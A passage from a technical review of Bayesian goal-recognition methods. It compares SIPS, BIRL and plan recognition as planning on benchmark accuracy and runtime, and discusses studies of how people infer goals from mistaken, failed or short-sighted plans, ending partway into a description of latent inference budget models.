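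The researchers tested the method on 45 generated paths in five two-dimensional scenes, each with three possible goals. They compared it with a rule that favours the nearest goal and with a Laplace approximation, which assumes that paths to a goal cluster around the single optimal one. They evaluated the predictions using the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth. Lower scores are better, and assigning each goal a probability of one third would score 0.67.

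After a fifth of the path, the new method scored 0.48, the nearest-goal rule 0.67 and the Laplace approximation 0.68, so the two simpler methods did no better than an observer that had seen nothing. The Laplace approximation gave the true goal a higher probability on average than the new method did, 0.60 against 0.53, but it sometimes gave a wrong goal a very high probability. It ignores the possibility of an agent going around an obstacle either way. By halfway, when there was less doubt about the route, the Laplace approximation was ahead, with a score of 0.25 against the new method's 0.33.

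Early calibration matters most for a robot that has to start helping before the person's goal is obvious. But the method used 600 particles, and the improvements the researchers list include making it faster, making it more accurate, and extending it to more dimensions.

They also hoped to combine it with planning at the level of whole tasks. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) comes close to this with two layers of Boltzmann choice. The agent first chooses an outline of a plan, such as which regions to pass through, and then a path that carries it out. Each layer has its own reliability parameter, so the observer can model someone who chooses routes poorly but follows them precisely, or the reverse. An outline is more likely to be chosen if there are many nearly optimal ways to carry it out, so a wide passage can be preferable to a slightly shorter one that leaves no room for error.

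## Speed and accuracy on the same tasks

The 2020 SIPS paper is still the most direct comparison of SIPS, full policy computation and plan recognition as planning, with all three tested on the same problems. Its timings are old, and newer versions of SIPS run much faster.

### Four domains and four methods

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used four domains. The smallest, Taxi, has 125 states, and the largest, the computer-security problem Intrusion Detection, has about 10³⁰. Taxi has three candidate goals, as does Doors, Keys & Gems; Block Words has five and Intrusion Detection has 20. In each domain, some test agents followed optimal plans. The others planned with limited budgets, using the same model and settings that SIPS assumed.

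SIPS used ten particles per goal, and PRP used the extra-cost formula. Sampled BIRL updated randomly chosen states, while advance-access BIRL updated only the states the test agents would visit.

In the table, accuracy is the share of trajectories in which the true goal ranked first three quarters of the way through. Start-up cost is the time before the first inference, and marginal cost is the time for each further step. For BIRL, the last column counts value updates, including repeats. The PRP rows give separate figures for optimal and non-optimal agents, in that order.

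| Domain and method | Accuracy | Start-up (s) | Marginal (s) | States visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Taxi** | | | | |
| SIPS | 0.67 | 13.0 | 1.80 | 1,429 |
| Sampled BIRL | 0.92 | 2.2 | <0.01 | 10,000 |
| Advance-access BIRL | 0.86 | 1.6 | <0.01 | 2,500 |
| PRP | 1.00 / 1.00 | 13.2 / 13.3 | 6.2 / 7.3 | 6,830 / 8,840 |
| **Doors, Keys & Gems** | | | | |
| SIPS | 0.74 | 3.3 | 0.70 | 2,099 |
| Sampled BIRL | 0.33 | 3,326 | 0.12 | 250,000 |
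| Advance-access BIRL | 0.80 | 150 | 0.12 | 10,000 |
| PRP | 1.00 / 0.83 | 5.3 / 4.7 | 3.1 / 3.0 | 5,970 / 6,150 |
| **Block Words** | | | | |
| SIPS | 0.91 | 20.8 | 2.46 | 2,506 |
| Sampled BIRL | 0.56 | 687 | 0.27 | 250,000 |
| Advance-access BIRL | 0.96 | 22.2 | 0.05 | 10,000 |
| PRP | 1.00 / 1.00 | 25.6 / 40.5 | 26.5 / 38.9 | 3,980 / 5,660 |
| **Intrusion Detection** | | | | |
| SIPS | 0.87 | 375 | 6.60 | 13,321 |
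| Sampled BIRL | 0.05 | 18,038 | 0.75 | 250,000 |
| Advance-access BIRL | 1.00 | 98 | 0.02 | 10,000 |
| PRP | 1.00 / 1.00 | 246 / 281 | 381 / 332 | 75,700 / 51,900 |

### Full policies win when the domain is small

On Taxi, sampled BIRL was more accurate than SIPS, started sooner and then took almost no time per step. Its 10,000 updates were enough to update each of the 125 states about 80 times, and the values converged. SIPS made 1,429 visits to the same 125 states because each particle runs its own search and cannot reuse the others' results.

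One of the paper's reviewers asked why BIRL did better here. Part of the answer may be that SIPS commits to a goal too early. A quarter of the way through, PRP still gave every goal a probability of one third in every trajectory. The taxi probably has to collect its passenger first, so its early moves fit every goal equally well. At that point, the probability SIPS gave the true goal varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.3, and much of that variation is probably chance. If resampling removes the true goal by chance, this version of SIPS cannot bring it back.

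### Why random sampling failed elsewhere

In Doors, Keys & Gems and Intrusion Detection, sampled BIRL did no better than a random guess. In Block Words it ranked the true goal first 56 per cent of the time, but gave it an average probability of only 0.21, compared with 0.20 for a uniform guess over five words. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write both that 250,000 updates were enough for the values to converge in Block Words and that the values converged only in Taxi. The results fit the second statement, since advance-access BIRL used the same formula and reached 96 per cent.

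A simple calculation reproduces the failure. In Doors, Keys & Gems, which has about 100,000 states, 250,000 random updates reach each state 2.5 times on average. Each update can move a value only one step further from the goal, so the value spreads only if the updates come in the right order. Along a single route, the chance that it reaches a state five steps from the goal is about 11 per cent, and the chance that it reaches one ten steps away is about 0.03 per cent. Even with a million updates, the chance of reaching a state 20 steps away is less than 1 per cent, which fits the finding that running the algorithm for that long barely helped. In Intrusion Detection, the sampler would almost certainly never draw a state that the agent visits.

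By the three-quarter mark, advance-access BIRL ranked goals more accurately than SIPS in all four domains, so optimal policies with noisy actions can support good inferences about agents like these. The gap was small in two of the domains. The published fractions are consistent with 35 test trajectories in Doors, Keys & Gems and 45 in Block Words. If those counts are right, advance-access BIRL got two more trajectories right in each.

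After a quarter of the trajectory, SIPS ranked the true goal first more often than advance-access BIRL in Taxi, Block Words and Doors, Keys & Gems. Its lead was largest in Doors, Keys & Gems, at 74 per cent against 44 per cent. The exception was Intrusion Detection, where advance-access BIRL ranked the true goal first 94 per cent of the time and SIPS 65 per cent.

SIPS was also much faster than sampled BIRL, though the speedup was somewhat smaller than the "several orders of magnitude" that the researchers say was common. With each method's start-up time spread over the trajectory, SIPS was about 180 times faster per step in Doors, Keys & Gems, 38 times faster in Intrusion Detection and 15 times faster in Block Words.

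### The most accurate method was usually the slowest

By the three-quarter mark, PRP ranked the true goal first every time, except for non-optimal agents in Doors, Keys & Gems. To do this, it replanned for every goal at every step. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that it took up to 30 times as long as SIPS, which matches the marginal runtimes for optimal agents in Intrusion Detection, 381 seconds for PRP and 12 for SIPS. For non-optimal agents in that domain, the marginal runtimes were 332 and 3.9 seconds, a ratio of 85. With start-up included, PRP took about 12 times as long as SIPS in Intrusion Detection and about four times as long in Doors, Keys & Gems, which has far fewer goals.

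This advantage does not extend to the first inference. In Intrusion Detection, SIPS took 375 seconds to produce it, longer than PRP, because all 200 particles had to form a plan. Each later inference took under seven seconds.

PRP's perfect rankings can also come with low confidence. Halfway through the Taxi trajectories, it ranked the true goal first every time but gave it an average probability of only about 0.36. A robot that had to be fairly sure of the goal before acting would not yet be able to act.

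### When precomputation pays for itself

A full policy costs more at the start and less afterwards, so with enough observations it should eventually become the cheaper method. For sampled BIRL and SIPS in Doors, Keys & Gems, the number of steps needed is

(3,326 − 3.3) / (0.70 − 0.12) ≈ 5,700

The same calculation gives about 300 steps for Block Words and 3,000 for Intrusion Detection. The figures for all three domains are hypothetical, because the values had not converged and the finished table was of little or no use. Advance-access BIRL produced a useful table for Doors, Keys & Gems, and its total computation would fall below that of SIPS after about 250 steps. In Taxi and Intrusion Detection, it used less computation than SIPS from the beginning.

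This treats the observations as one long trajectory, so it counts SIPS's start-up time only once. In practice, SIPS starts again with each new agent, whereas one table works for every agent in the same maze with the same candidate goals. The average times imply that a trajectory in Doors, Keys & Gems lasted about 21 steps. SIPS takes about 18 seconds on a trajectory of that length, and an observer with a table takes 2.5. The table therefore saves 15.5 seconds per trajectory, which makes up for the time needed to compute it after about 215 trajectories (4,500 steps), or after ten with advance access.

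A camera in a railway station could record 215 people in a few minutes. The observer could also use records of where people usually walk to decide which states to solve first, which is close to having advance access.

Random sampling was an inefficient way to build the table. Actions in Doors, Keys & Gems are deterministic, so an algorithm that worked outward from each gem would need to update each state only about once. It would make 100,000 updates instead of 250,000, which would take roughly 22 minutes at the recorded speed, and the values would be correct. The break-even point would fall to about 2,300 steps, but Intrusion Detection would still be far too large for a full table.

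### Different languages and machines

The timings reflect differences in programming language and processor as well as in the algorithms. SIPS and PRP ran in Julia on a 1.9 GHz processor, and BIRL ran in Python on a 2.9 GHz one. The timings for SIPS and PRP are more comparable with each other than with BIRL's, because both ran on the same machine and used the same implementation of A*.

BIRL used PDDLGym, a library that turns planning problems into environments for reinforcement learning. Silver and Chitnis (2020) timed the library on a laptop with the same processor speed and memory as the BIRL machine. PDDLGym simulated about 7,000 steps a second in a block-stacking domain and about 900 in one called Doors. The BIRL runs show a similar pattern. Each update took about 2.7 milliseconds in Block Words and 13 in Doors, Keys & Gems, though the two domains have roughly the same number of states.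 So part of the 3,326-second start-up time probably comes from a slow simulator.

SIPS also had a slow simulator. The 2020 version used an interpreter, which works out an action's effects from its written description every time the action occurs. JuliaPlanners' *Speeding Up PDDL.jl* describes a compiler that translates the descriptions into machine code beforehand. On block-stacking problems, planning with the compiler is 10 times faster than with the interpreter and 20 times faster than with a planner written in Python. By those figures, the interpreter is only about twice as fast as the Python planner, so the choice of language cannot explain a start-up time a thousand times longer.

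It could easily reverse the smaller differences, however, and the break-even point depends on those. If SIPS ran ten times faster, it would take 0.07 seconds for each additional step in Doors, Keys & Gems. BIRL took 0.12 seconds, so it would never make up the time spent building its table. But 0.12 seconds is a long time to look up a few numbers, and a well-written program would need almost none. If lookups took no time and SIPS ran ten times faster, a table that took 3,326 seconds to build would break even after about 47,500 steps.

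Counting states instead of seconds avoids some of these problems, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer the count as a measure that does not depend on the machine. But SIPS compares better with BIRL on this count than on running time, because the count omits the work of calculating a fairly elaborate heuristic for the states SIPS considers. In Block Words, SIPS spent roughly 19 milliseconds on each state it visited, about seven times as long as BIRL spent on an update.

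### A setting that flattened BIRL's probabilities

For these tests the researchers set BIRL's reliability parameter, α, to 1, because that had worked well in preliminary trials. Rewards were at most 1, so every action's value lay between 0 and 1, and the best action was at most about 2.7 times as likely as the worst. With this setting, an agent with two options could choose a useless one more than a quarter of the time, even when it was about to reach its goal.

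An agent's choices are closer to random when it is farther from its goal. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a gem ten steps away at each end, and the discount rate is 0.9. A step toward the left-hand gem is worth 0.387 to an agent that wants that gem, and a step away is worth 0.314. With α at 1, the agent steps toward the gem it wants with probability 0.52. An observer that sees it walk five steps to the left gives the left-hand gem a probability of only 59 per cent. With α at 5, the value the researchers used when comparing BIRL with people, the same five steps raise that probability to 86 per cent.

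The ranking is the same in both cases, so the choice of α matters much less for the accuracy figures in the table than for the paper's other measure, the average probability of the true goal. In Doors, Keys & Gems, that probability was 0.61 for SIPS and 0.42 for advance-access BIRL three quarters of the way through. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute SIPS's higher probabilities to its assumption that agents err in planning instead of acting. That is probably part of the reason, but a BIRL observer with α at 1 would be uncertain about the goal however good its policies were.

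### Missing rejuvenation and borrowed test data

Leaving out rejuvenation made SIPS faster but probably less accurate, and the results for non-optimal agents in Intrusion Detection suggest why. The average probability of the true goal was 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.41, both halfway and three quarters of the way through the trajectories. These figures would result if SIPS gave the true goal a probability of nearly 1 in four fifths of the trajectories and nearly 0 in the rest. This suggests that when SIPS was wrong at the halfway point, it gave almost all the probability to wrong goals and had not corrected the error by the three-quarter point.

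The choice of test agents gave SIPS an advantage. A reviewer called the evaluation circular, because the same planning model produced the non-optimal trajectories and then interpreted them. The reviewer compared this with generating data from a particular statistical model, fitting that model to the data, and concluding that it is the right model for everything. In reply, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues added tests on people and on agents that planned differently. (A later section covers the results.)

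Even with this advantage, SIPS ranked goals less accurately than PRP on the same trajectories. At the three-quarter mark, SIPS scored 0.67 against PRP's 1.00 in Taxi, 0.70 against 0.83 in Doors, Keys & Gems, 0.97 against 1.00 in Block Words, and 0.80 against 1.00 in Intrusion Detection. On average, no method can rank goals better than exact Bayesian inference with the model that generated the data. SIPS had essentially that model, so most of the shortfall must come from approximating exact inference with ten particles per goal. More particles might have closed the gap, but would have required proportionally more computation.

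PRP also had favourable conditions. The optimal agents behaved as its formula assumes, and most of the domains have no dead ends, where the formula fails. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the benchmark therefore does not test what SIPS does best, recognising the goal behind a failed plan.

Another reviewer found the published table confusing because it prints the best result in each domain in bold but excludes advance-access BIRL from the comparison. The exclusion is reasonable, since no one could use that method on a live agent. However, a reader who looks only at the bold figures will take SIPS's 0.87 as the best result in Intrusion Detection, although another row has 1.00.

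### Later comparisons

An independent test of the SIPS code gave much worse results. *Improved Inference of Human Intent by Combining Plan Recognition and Language Feedback* (Idrees, Yun and colleagues, 2023) presents a robot that asks people questions when it is unsure what they are doing. The paper compares the robot's method with SIPS and with a recogniser based on a hierarchical task network, a hand-written description of how each task breaks down into smaller ones. In a block-stacking domain with five words, SIPS took 41 to 43 seconds per step, the robot's method took 17 to 29, and the task-network recogniser took 1 to 9. The robot's method was also about 30 per cent more accurate than SIPS. In a kitchen domain, SIPS found no workable plans.

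The 2020 paper reported an average of about 4 seconds per step for SIPS in Block Words, also with five goals. The later test was harder because the sensors were wrong up to a fifth of the time and, in half of the test categories, the simulated person switched back and forth between goals, which SIPS assumes never happens. On those trials the robot's method led by almost 43 per cent. The test is weak evidence about bounded planning in general, but it suggests that the 2020 code may perform poorly in a real kitchen.

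Precomputation has done better in later work than it did in 2020. In *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022) had a program learn the value of each action for each goal by trial and error before observing the agent. They tested it in three PDDLGym domains on 210 problems, each with four goals chosen to be hard to tell apart. The program performed about as well as a leading planning-based recogniser, and better when some observations were wrong.

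Their program stopped learning long before its values converged and was still poor at reaching the goals, yet the values were good enough to tell the goals apart. A likely reason for the contrast with sampled BIRL is that a program learning by trial and error learns from states an agent can reach, instead of states drawn at random from the whole domain. In two of their three scoring methods, the probability of an action is also proportional to its value, with no exponential. In the corridor, a step toward a gem is then always about 1.23 times as likely as a step away, however far off the gem is.

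Other comparisons have judged models by how closely they agree with people. In *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024) found that a model with an online planner matched people's inferences about a box-pushing puzzle more closely than existing algorithms did.

Researchers now often report the time spent before and after the agent starts to move separately, which makes it possible to calculate a break-even point. On a dataset of thousands of problems, the method in *Real-time goal recognition using approximations in Euclidean space* was more accurate than three online recognisers and faster once the agent was moving, but it needed more computation beforehand. *Online Goal Recognition using Path Signature and Dynamic Time Warping* (2026) reports both times and the number of calls to the planner. That number does not depend on the programming language,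 but a one-millisecond call counts the same as a one-minute call.

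## Inferring goals from mistaken and failed plans

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' benchmark hardly tests failed plans, but they examined them in four demonstrations and a small study of human judgement. Alanqary and colleagues later ran larger experiments. The methods give different results for failed plans because they model different kinds of mistake.

### Slips, short-sighted plans and confused goals

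An agent that opens B1 may have slipped, meaning that it departed from a sound plan, or it may have done what it intended under a short-sighted plan.

An agent with a confused goal plans and acts well, but temporarily pursues something slightly different from what it wants. Alanqary and colleagues give the example of someone stacking lettered blocks to spell a word, who cannot remember whether it is "fiery" or "firey".

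Their model has a separate factor for each error. Let g be the agent's original goal and gᵢ the goal it has in mind at step i. Then

P(actions | g) = Σ ∏ P(gᵢ | gᵢ₋₁, g) × P(pᵢ | sᵢ, pᵢ₋₁, gᵢ) × P(aᵢ | sᵢ, pᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the goals and plans the agent might have had in mind. At each step there is a small probability that the agent confuses its goal with a similar one or, if it is already confused, remembers the original. The plan factor is the random, budgeted search from SIPS. In the action factor, the agent usually does what it planned and occasionally takes some other action at random.

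An observer that models slips in action separately from errors in planning can use the length of a mistake as evidence about its cause. Suppose a person leaving home takes a wrong step by accident one time in 20, and forgets the keys in one plan in 100. If they take one step out of the door without the keys, a slip is five times as likely as a forgetful plan. If they take two steps, a forgetful plan is four times as likely as two slips, which have a probability of 1 in 400.

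The other likelihoods can represent some of these errors only by treating them as something else.

| Error | Boltzmann choice over a full policy | PRP's extra-cost formula | SIPS, 2020 | Alanqary and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Directly | As extra cost, if the goal stays reachable | As an error in the observer's perception | Directly |
| Short-sighted plan | As a series of slips | As extra cost, if the goal stays reachable | Directly | Directly |
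| Confused goal | As a series of slips | As extra cost, if the goal stays reachable | Only if a poor search happens to produce the same actions | Directly |

People make other errors besides these three. *HelpMeOut* (2026), a benchmark for systems that watch people do household tasks, sorts errors into nine categories based on neuropsychological research. They include omitting a step, doing steps in the wrong order, and capture, in which a familiar routine takes over from the intended one. Omissions make up 42 per cent of the benchmark's 12,746 errors, but the researchers inserted the errors into simulated behaviour, so this is not an estimate of how often people forget things.

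*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) reports how often attempts failed and mistakes occurred among 64 people who thought aloud while playing puzzle games whose rules they had to discover. In about 137,000 actions, the researchers counted 1,002 failed attempts to reach a goal or subgoal, 136 slips, and 15 firm but false beliefs about the rules. Players recovered from more than 90 per cent of the failed attempts and nearly all of the slips.

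So failed attempts outnumbered slips by about seven to one, and people slipped on roughly one action in 1,000, far below the 5 per cent slip rate that best fitted people's judgements in the maze. The comparison is loose, since many attempts must have failed because the players were still learning the rules, and the dataset leaves out anyone who gave up. But it supports the assumption that people plan badly more often than they depart from their plans, which is why blue was so probable at door B1.

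### An agent that turns back

In the first of the 2020 demonstrations, the agent wants a blue gem behind two doors. It takes one key, walks past another, unlocks the first door, and then has to go back for the key it left behind.

At first, SIPS rates none of the three gems as clearly more probable than the others. Yellow becomes the most probable goal once the agent has taken the first key, and its probability rises further when the agent passes the second key and unlocks the door. When the agent turns back, blue becomes the most probable. People's judgements changed in the same way. On this trajectory, their average judgements had a correlation of 0.99 with SIPS's probabilities and 0.80 with those of advance-access BIRL.

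PRP had almost ruled out blue before the agent turned, and it gave blue a very low probability for several steps afterwards. To see why in a simplified case, suppose the agent has walked five steps past the second key, directly toward yellow. A plan for blue that includes those steps must also include five steps back, so it has ten extra steps. With β at 1, yellow is then about 22,000 times more probable than blue. When the agent takes one step back, yellow's plan becomes two steps longer and blue's stays the same, so yellow is still about 3,000 times more probable. The two gems become equally probable only when the agent is back at the key.

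BIRL's estimate shifts gradually because it treats every step back as a separate slip by an agent that might still want yellow. Suppose yellow is five steps ahead and blue is 15 steps behind. With the discount rate of 0.9 and α of 5 used in the demonstrations, the agent steps back with probability 0.55 if it wants blue and 0.35 if it wants yellow. Each of the first few steps back therefore multiplies the odds on blue by only about 1.6. In the demonstration, advance-access BIRL still gave yellow a high probability well after the agent had turned.

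When the real agent turns back, a simulated agent in SIPS that is partway through a plan for yellow keeps walking. After one step the two are two squares apart, and given the observation noise, this multiplies the simulated agent's weight by e⁻³², or about one in 80 trillion. A simulated agent whose goal is blue may have reached the end of a short plan at the same moment, searched again, and found that it needs to go back for the other key. In a second demonstration with backtracking, SIPS settled on blue at step 20, as soon as the agent turned.

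The drawback is that the 2020 model does not account for slips, so it would react the same way if an agent that wanted yellow stepped back by accident.

### An agent that can no longer succeed

In the third demonstration, the agent never recovers. It picks up a key and walks past the door that leads to the red gem. At step 19 it ignores two more keys and turns toward the first of two doors in front of the blue gem. At step 21 it opens that door with its only key and can then no longer reach any of the three gems.

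SIPS no longer rates the red gem as a likely goal once the agent passes that gem's door. It rates the blue gem as the most likely goal from step 19, and continues to do so after the failure. As in the puzzle, its simulated agents ignore doors when they estimate distances. Their short searches therefore often end near the blue gem, and they turn toward the first door as the real agent does.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that advance-access BIRL favoured red almost from the start, because discounting biased it toward nearer gems. Red's probability fell slightly as the agent moved away, but it was still the highest at step 21. It then stopped changing, because once every gem is out of reach, every action is worth zero under every goal, and the agent's actions provide no further evidence about its goal.

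PRP did not raise blue's probability at step 19, since going to the door without the other keys is not an efficient way to get the blue gem. At step 21 it had no plan for any goal, so it gave each a probability of one third, including red, which it had previously eliminated.

In the fourth demonstration, the agent makes a similar mistake but can still reach the yellow gem. PRP inferred that its goal was the yellow gem and BIRL inferred the red, while SIPS identified the blue gem as the goal slightly before the failure. For a robot helper, PRP's error is more dangerous than assigning each gem a probability of one third, which would at least give the robot a reason to ask. A robot that was certain about yellow would fetch the wrong gem.

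The researchers chose these trajectories to show what their model could do. The simulated agents used walking distance as their heuristic in the third demonstration and Manhattan distance in the other three.

### The pilot comparison with people

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested whether SIPS updates its inferences about goals as people do. They showed volunteers from MIT ten trajectories, four optimal and six with notable mistakes or failures. Every six steps, the volunteers picked the most likely gem and used sliders to rate how likely the others were relative to it. Across all the trajectories, their average ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with SIPS's inferences and 0.51 with those of advance-access BIRL.

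The study was very small, with eight volunteers according to the main text and five according to the supplement. It also left out PRP, and BIRL's discounting put it at a disadvantage unrelated to how people think about planning. The gap between 0.89 and 0.51 is large enough to suggest a real difference, but it doesn't show that bounded planning is the reason.

### Removing one kind of error at a time

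Alanqary and colleagues designed their experiments to identify the reason. They compared their full model, and versions that each lacked one kind of error, with a Boltzmann-rational agent that is penalised for every step and so has no bias toward nearer goals. As with advance-access BIRL, they computed values only for states in the test trajectories.

The first experiment used Doors, Keys & Gems. The researchers designed 16 trajectories in four groups: optimal behaviour, irreversible planning mistakes, short-sighted plans that forced the agent to backtrack, and a few false steps that the agent quickly corrected. They recruited 20 people online and analysed the answers of 18. Whenever the animation paused, participants chose the gem or gems most likely to be the agent's goal, and they earned more for giving the true goal a higher probability. The model did not include confused goals in this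 experiment, since one gem is hard to mistake for another.

In one trajectory, the agent uses a key on the first of two doors to the red gem without collecting the two keys it will need. People and the full model both settled on red as soon as the first door opened. Under the Boltzmann model, red became less probable at that moment and yellow became more probable, because yellow was the only gem the agent could reach without a key.

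In a workshop version of the paper, the full model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.88 with people's over all 16 trajectories, the highest of any model. The full model also fitted best on both groups of planning mistakes, but the Boltzmann model and the version without planning mistakes did slightly better on the false steps. Approximation error may partly explain this, since few particles will contain the same slip as the agent's.

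The second experiment used Block Words, with five possible words. The researchers again designed 16 trajectories, this time with misspellings instead of irreversible failures. Each participant saw ten of them, and the analysis covered 27 of the 32 people recruited. In one trajectory, the agent tries to spell "cower" but stacks "cwoer". People recognised the word once all five letters were in the tower. The full model also inferred it, because it treats a confused goal as a random rearrangement of the right letters, and no rearrangement of "power" contains a C.

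The Boltzmann model gave "cower" and "power" equal probability until the agent placed the last letter, because the tower is equally far from both words. For either one, the agent must remove C, W and O, put W and O back in the right order, and then add C or P.

The full model again had the highest overall correlation, at 0.89, but its advantage came from the misspellings. Other versions slightly outperformed it on planning mistakes and slips, and the Boltzmann model did surprisingly well on planning mistakes. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that these mistakes were too short to matter, since the agent could undo them in one or two actions and an observer could take them for slips. The version without slips did worst in every group.

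The evidence that people allow for short-sighted planning therefore comes mainly from the maze, where a bad plan wastes many steps or cannot be undone. This evidence is also somewhat weaker than the correlations suggest. In the workshop version, the researchers chose the best settings for each model on each trajectory separately, reasoning that people adjust to the individual they are watching. The full model has more settings than the Boltzmann model, which has only α, so it would probably fit better even if both described people equally well. The versions with one error removed are a fairer comparison, because they share most of the full model's settings.

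### Agreeing with people and being right

These correlations measure agreement with human observers, who can be wrong. The experiments also could not show how often observers are wrong about real agents, because the "true goal" of each trajectory was the one its designers had in mind. The designers also put mistakes into three of the four groups, and someone who has just watched several agents make mistakes may be more likely to see the next odd action as a mistake.

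To check how accurately people infer an agent's goal, a researcher needs to know the actual goal. Surendran and Wagner (2022), in *That was not what I was aiming at!*, had ten people throw a ball at assigned squares in a grid of nine. Of 1,227 throws, 47 per cent missed the intended square. People who watched videos of the throws named the intended square 33 per cent of the time from the front, 25 per cent from the side and 16 per cent from an angle, compared with 11 per cent for random guessing. An algorithm that gave the same answers as these viewers would be wrong at least two thirds of the time.

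The viewers had an unusually hard task, because the ball was in the picture for only a few frames and they had to work out both where it landed and where the thrower meant it to go. Throwing errors are also failures of execution, so they are weak evidence of how well people recognise a bad plan.

The study does show how much a good model of mistakes can help. Surendran and Wagner counted how often people aiming at one square hit each of the others. When they knew that a throw had missed its target and where it had landed, they could use these counts to identify the intended square 45 per cent of the time. The thrower's face also gave some information about whether the throw had gone where the thrower intended. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a program that analysed facial expressions from the front scored 0.29 at judging this, and the human viewers scored 0.14.

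People also make systematic errors when predicting what other people will do. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) showed participants a commuter who took the same route home either two or eight times before a shortcut opened. After two trips, 94 per cent of participants predicted that the commuter would take the shortcut, and after eight trips 86 per cent did. Yet in earlier research on virtual mazes, most people who had repeated a route nine times overlooked half of the shortcuts that later became available. Participants allowed for habit, but far too little, and an observer designed to agree with them would make the same error.

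### Impossible goals and hesitation

In the 2024 study of a box-pushing puzzle, Zhang and colleagues directly tested whether people will attribute a goal to an agent that cannot reach it. They analysed answers from 95 participants, who first tried to solve puzzles themselves. Some of these puzzles were impossible, and participants took an average of 15 steps to recognise that a puzzle had no solution. The participants then judged which of two places an agent was trying to push a box to.

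Before the agent moved, people slightly preferred the reachable place, giving it a probability of 0.56 on the maps designed to test the effect of actions. That probability fell to 0.24 when the agent moved toward the unreachable place. Evidently, people who have just failed to notice that a puzzle is impossible readily believe that someone else has missed it too. This agrees with the maze experiment and is evidence against any method that drops a goal as soon as no plan for it exists.

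Hesitation had less influence on people's judgments. On maps where one goal was easy and the other hard, people gave the easy goal a probability of 0.86 if the agent had moved quickly and 0.75 if it had paused first. A pause made almost no difference where it might have meant that the agent was choosing between two routes. The online-planner model that best matched people's judgments did not use timing.

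PRP's likelihood fitted people much worse, partly because of the choice of maps. On two of the three kinds of map, the researchers had made the actions fit both goals equally well under optimal planning, so PRP's likelihood could not distinguish the two goals.

Timing can matter more when someone makes a single choice. Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024), in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, found that people can learn what another person prefers just from how long they take to decide. Gershman and colleagues found that people take hesitation as a sign of planning instead of habit. If the agent paused for a long time before opening door B1, an observer should think an accident less likely, but none of the likelihoods in the table above uses timing.

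People also consider what they know about an agent when they interpret its mistakes. *Beyond rationality* reports that people quickly learn how a particular agent tends to move and discount this tendency when they interpret its actions. In a second experiment, participants were more likely to attribute an unnecessary movement to a goal if it was inefficient for that agent, regardless of how efficient the path was in absolute terms. A detour can therefore be much stronger evidence of a goal when the agent usually takes direct paths than when it always wanders.

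## Inferring how far an agent plans together with its goal

SIPS draws every search budget from the same fixed distribution, so when an agent wastes its only key on door B1, the observer learns something about its goal but nothing about how far ahead this particular agent tends to plan. A person watching would probably expect more short-sighted moves from it. An observer can learn how far ahead the agent tends to plan by inferring its budget along with its goal. This is difficult because different combinations of goal and budget can produce the same behaviour.

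### Two agents that take the same steps

Suppose the agent at the junction may take only one gem and prefers one to the other. It looks either four or ten steps ahead and heads for the best gem it can reach in that many steps. The red gem is three steps away and the blue gem eight, so an agent that looks four steps ahead does not realise that it could have the blue one.

| | Looks 4 steps ahead | Looks 10 steps ahead |
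|---|---|---|
| Prefers red | Walks toward red | Walks toward red |
| Prefers blue | Walks toward red | Opens A |

The agent walks toward red. With equal priors on the four combinations and a 5 per cent chance that the agent departs from its plan, the observer can almost rule out a far-sighted agent that prefers blue. The other three combinations are each about 33 per cent likely. Watching the rest of the walk does not help, because a far-sighted agent that prefers red and a short-sighted one that prefers blue take the same steps all the way to the gem. The observer therefore puts the probability that the agent prefers red at 66 per cent. An observer who assumed that every agent looks ten steps ahead would have put it at 97 per cent.

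Someone then puts the agent back at the junction with two keys instead of one. The agent can now reach the blue gem in four steps, by opening B1, stepping through, opening B2 and stepping through again. Both gems are within either horizon, so the agent's choice depends only on its preference. If it opens B1, the probability that it prefers blue rises to 95 per cent. The observer can also work out why the agent settled for red the first time, and assigns a probability of 93 per cent to the agent both preferring blue and looking four steps ahead.

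If the agent walks to red again, the observer is 99 per cent sure that it prefers red but still has almost no idea how far ahead it plans. To find out, the observer would need a puzzle in which the red gem is the more distant one.

The difference matters to a helper, because the short-sighted agent would benefit from a spare key and the one that prefers red would not. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, describe a similar agent, which prefers an orange star to a blue one but goes for the blue star when the orange one is harder to find. A helper who knew the agent's budget could suggest the first move.

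### Summing over budgets

In the latent inference budget model that Jacob and colleagues propose, each agent has its own probability distribution over budgets. Before each action, it draws a budget b and plans with it. The observer cannot see b, so the probability of an action is a sum over all the budgets the agent might have drawn:

P(a | s, R, agent) = Σ P(b | agent) × P(a | s, R, b)

The observer looks for the reward function R and the distributions of planning budgets that together make the observed actions most probable. Agents can share a reward function and differ only in their budgets, as chess players do if they all want to win. An observer with a short list of candidate goals could instead use the same likelihood in Bayes' rule.

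Computing the sum by running the planner separately for each budget from 1 to 100 would take 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 steps. Jacob and colleagues avoid these separate runs by using an anytime algorithm, which can stop at any point and still return a usable answer. They define it as an algorithm that passes through a series of internal states f₁, f₂, …, fₜ. It can compute each state from the previous one in constant time, and each state contains enough information to choose an action.

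A 100-step run of the planner passes through every state in which a shorter run would have stopped. The observer can therefore run the planner once, note the action probabilities after each step, and weight them by the probability that the agent's budget is that number of steps. This takes 100 planning steps, instead of the 5,050 needed to run the planner separately for each budget from 1 to 100.

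A single run of value iteration can also give an observer a policy for every planning horizon up to n. After n sweeps, the value table describes an agent that ignores rewards more than n steps away, so an observer who saves the table after each sweep gets the policies for shorter horizons without extra sweeps. Saving every table takes n times as much memory as keeping only the last one.

### A search that stops at a fixed depth

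Jacob and colleagues first tried the model in mazes with five exits, each with its own reward. The simulated agents plan by truncated breadth-first search:

1. For each available action, the agent notes the state that the action leads to.
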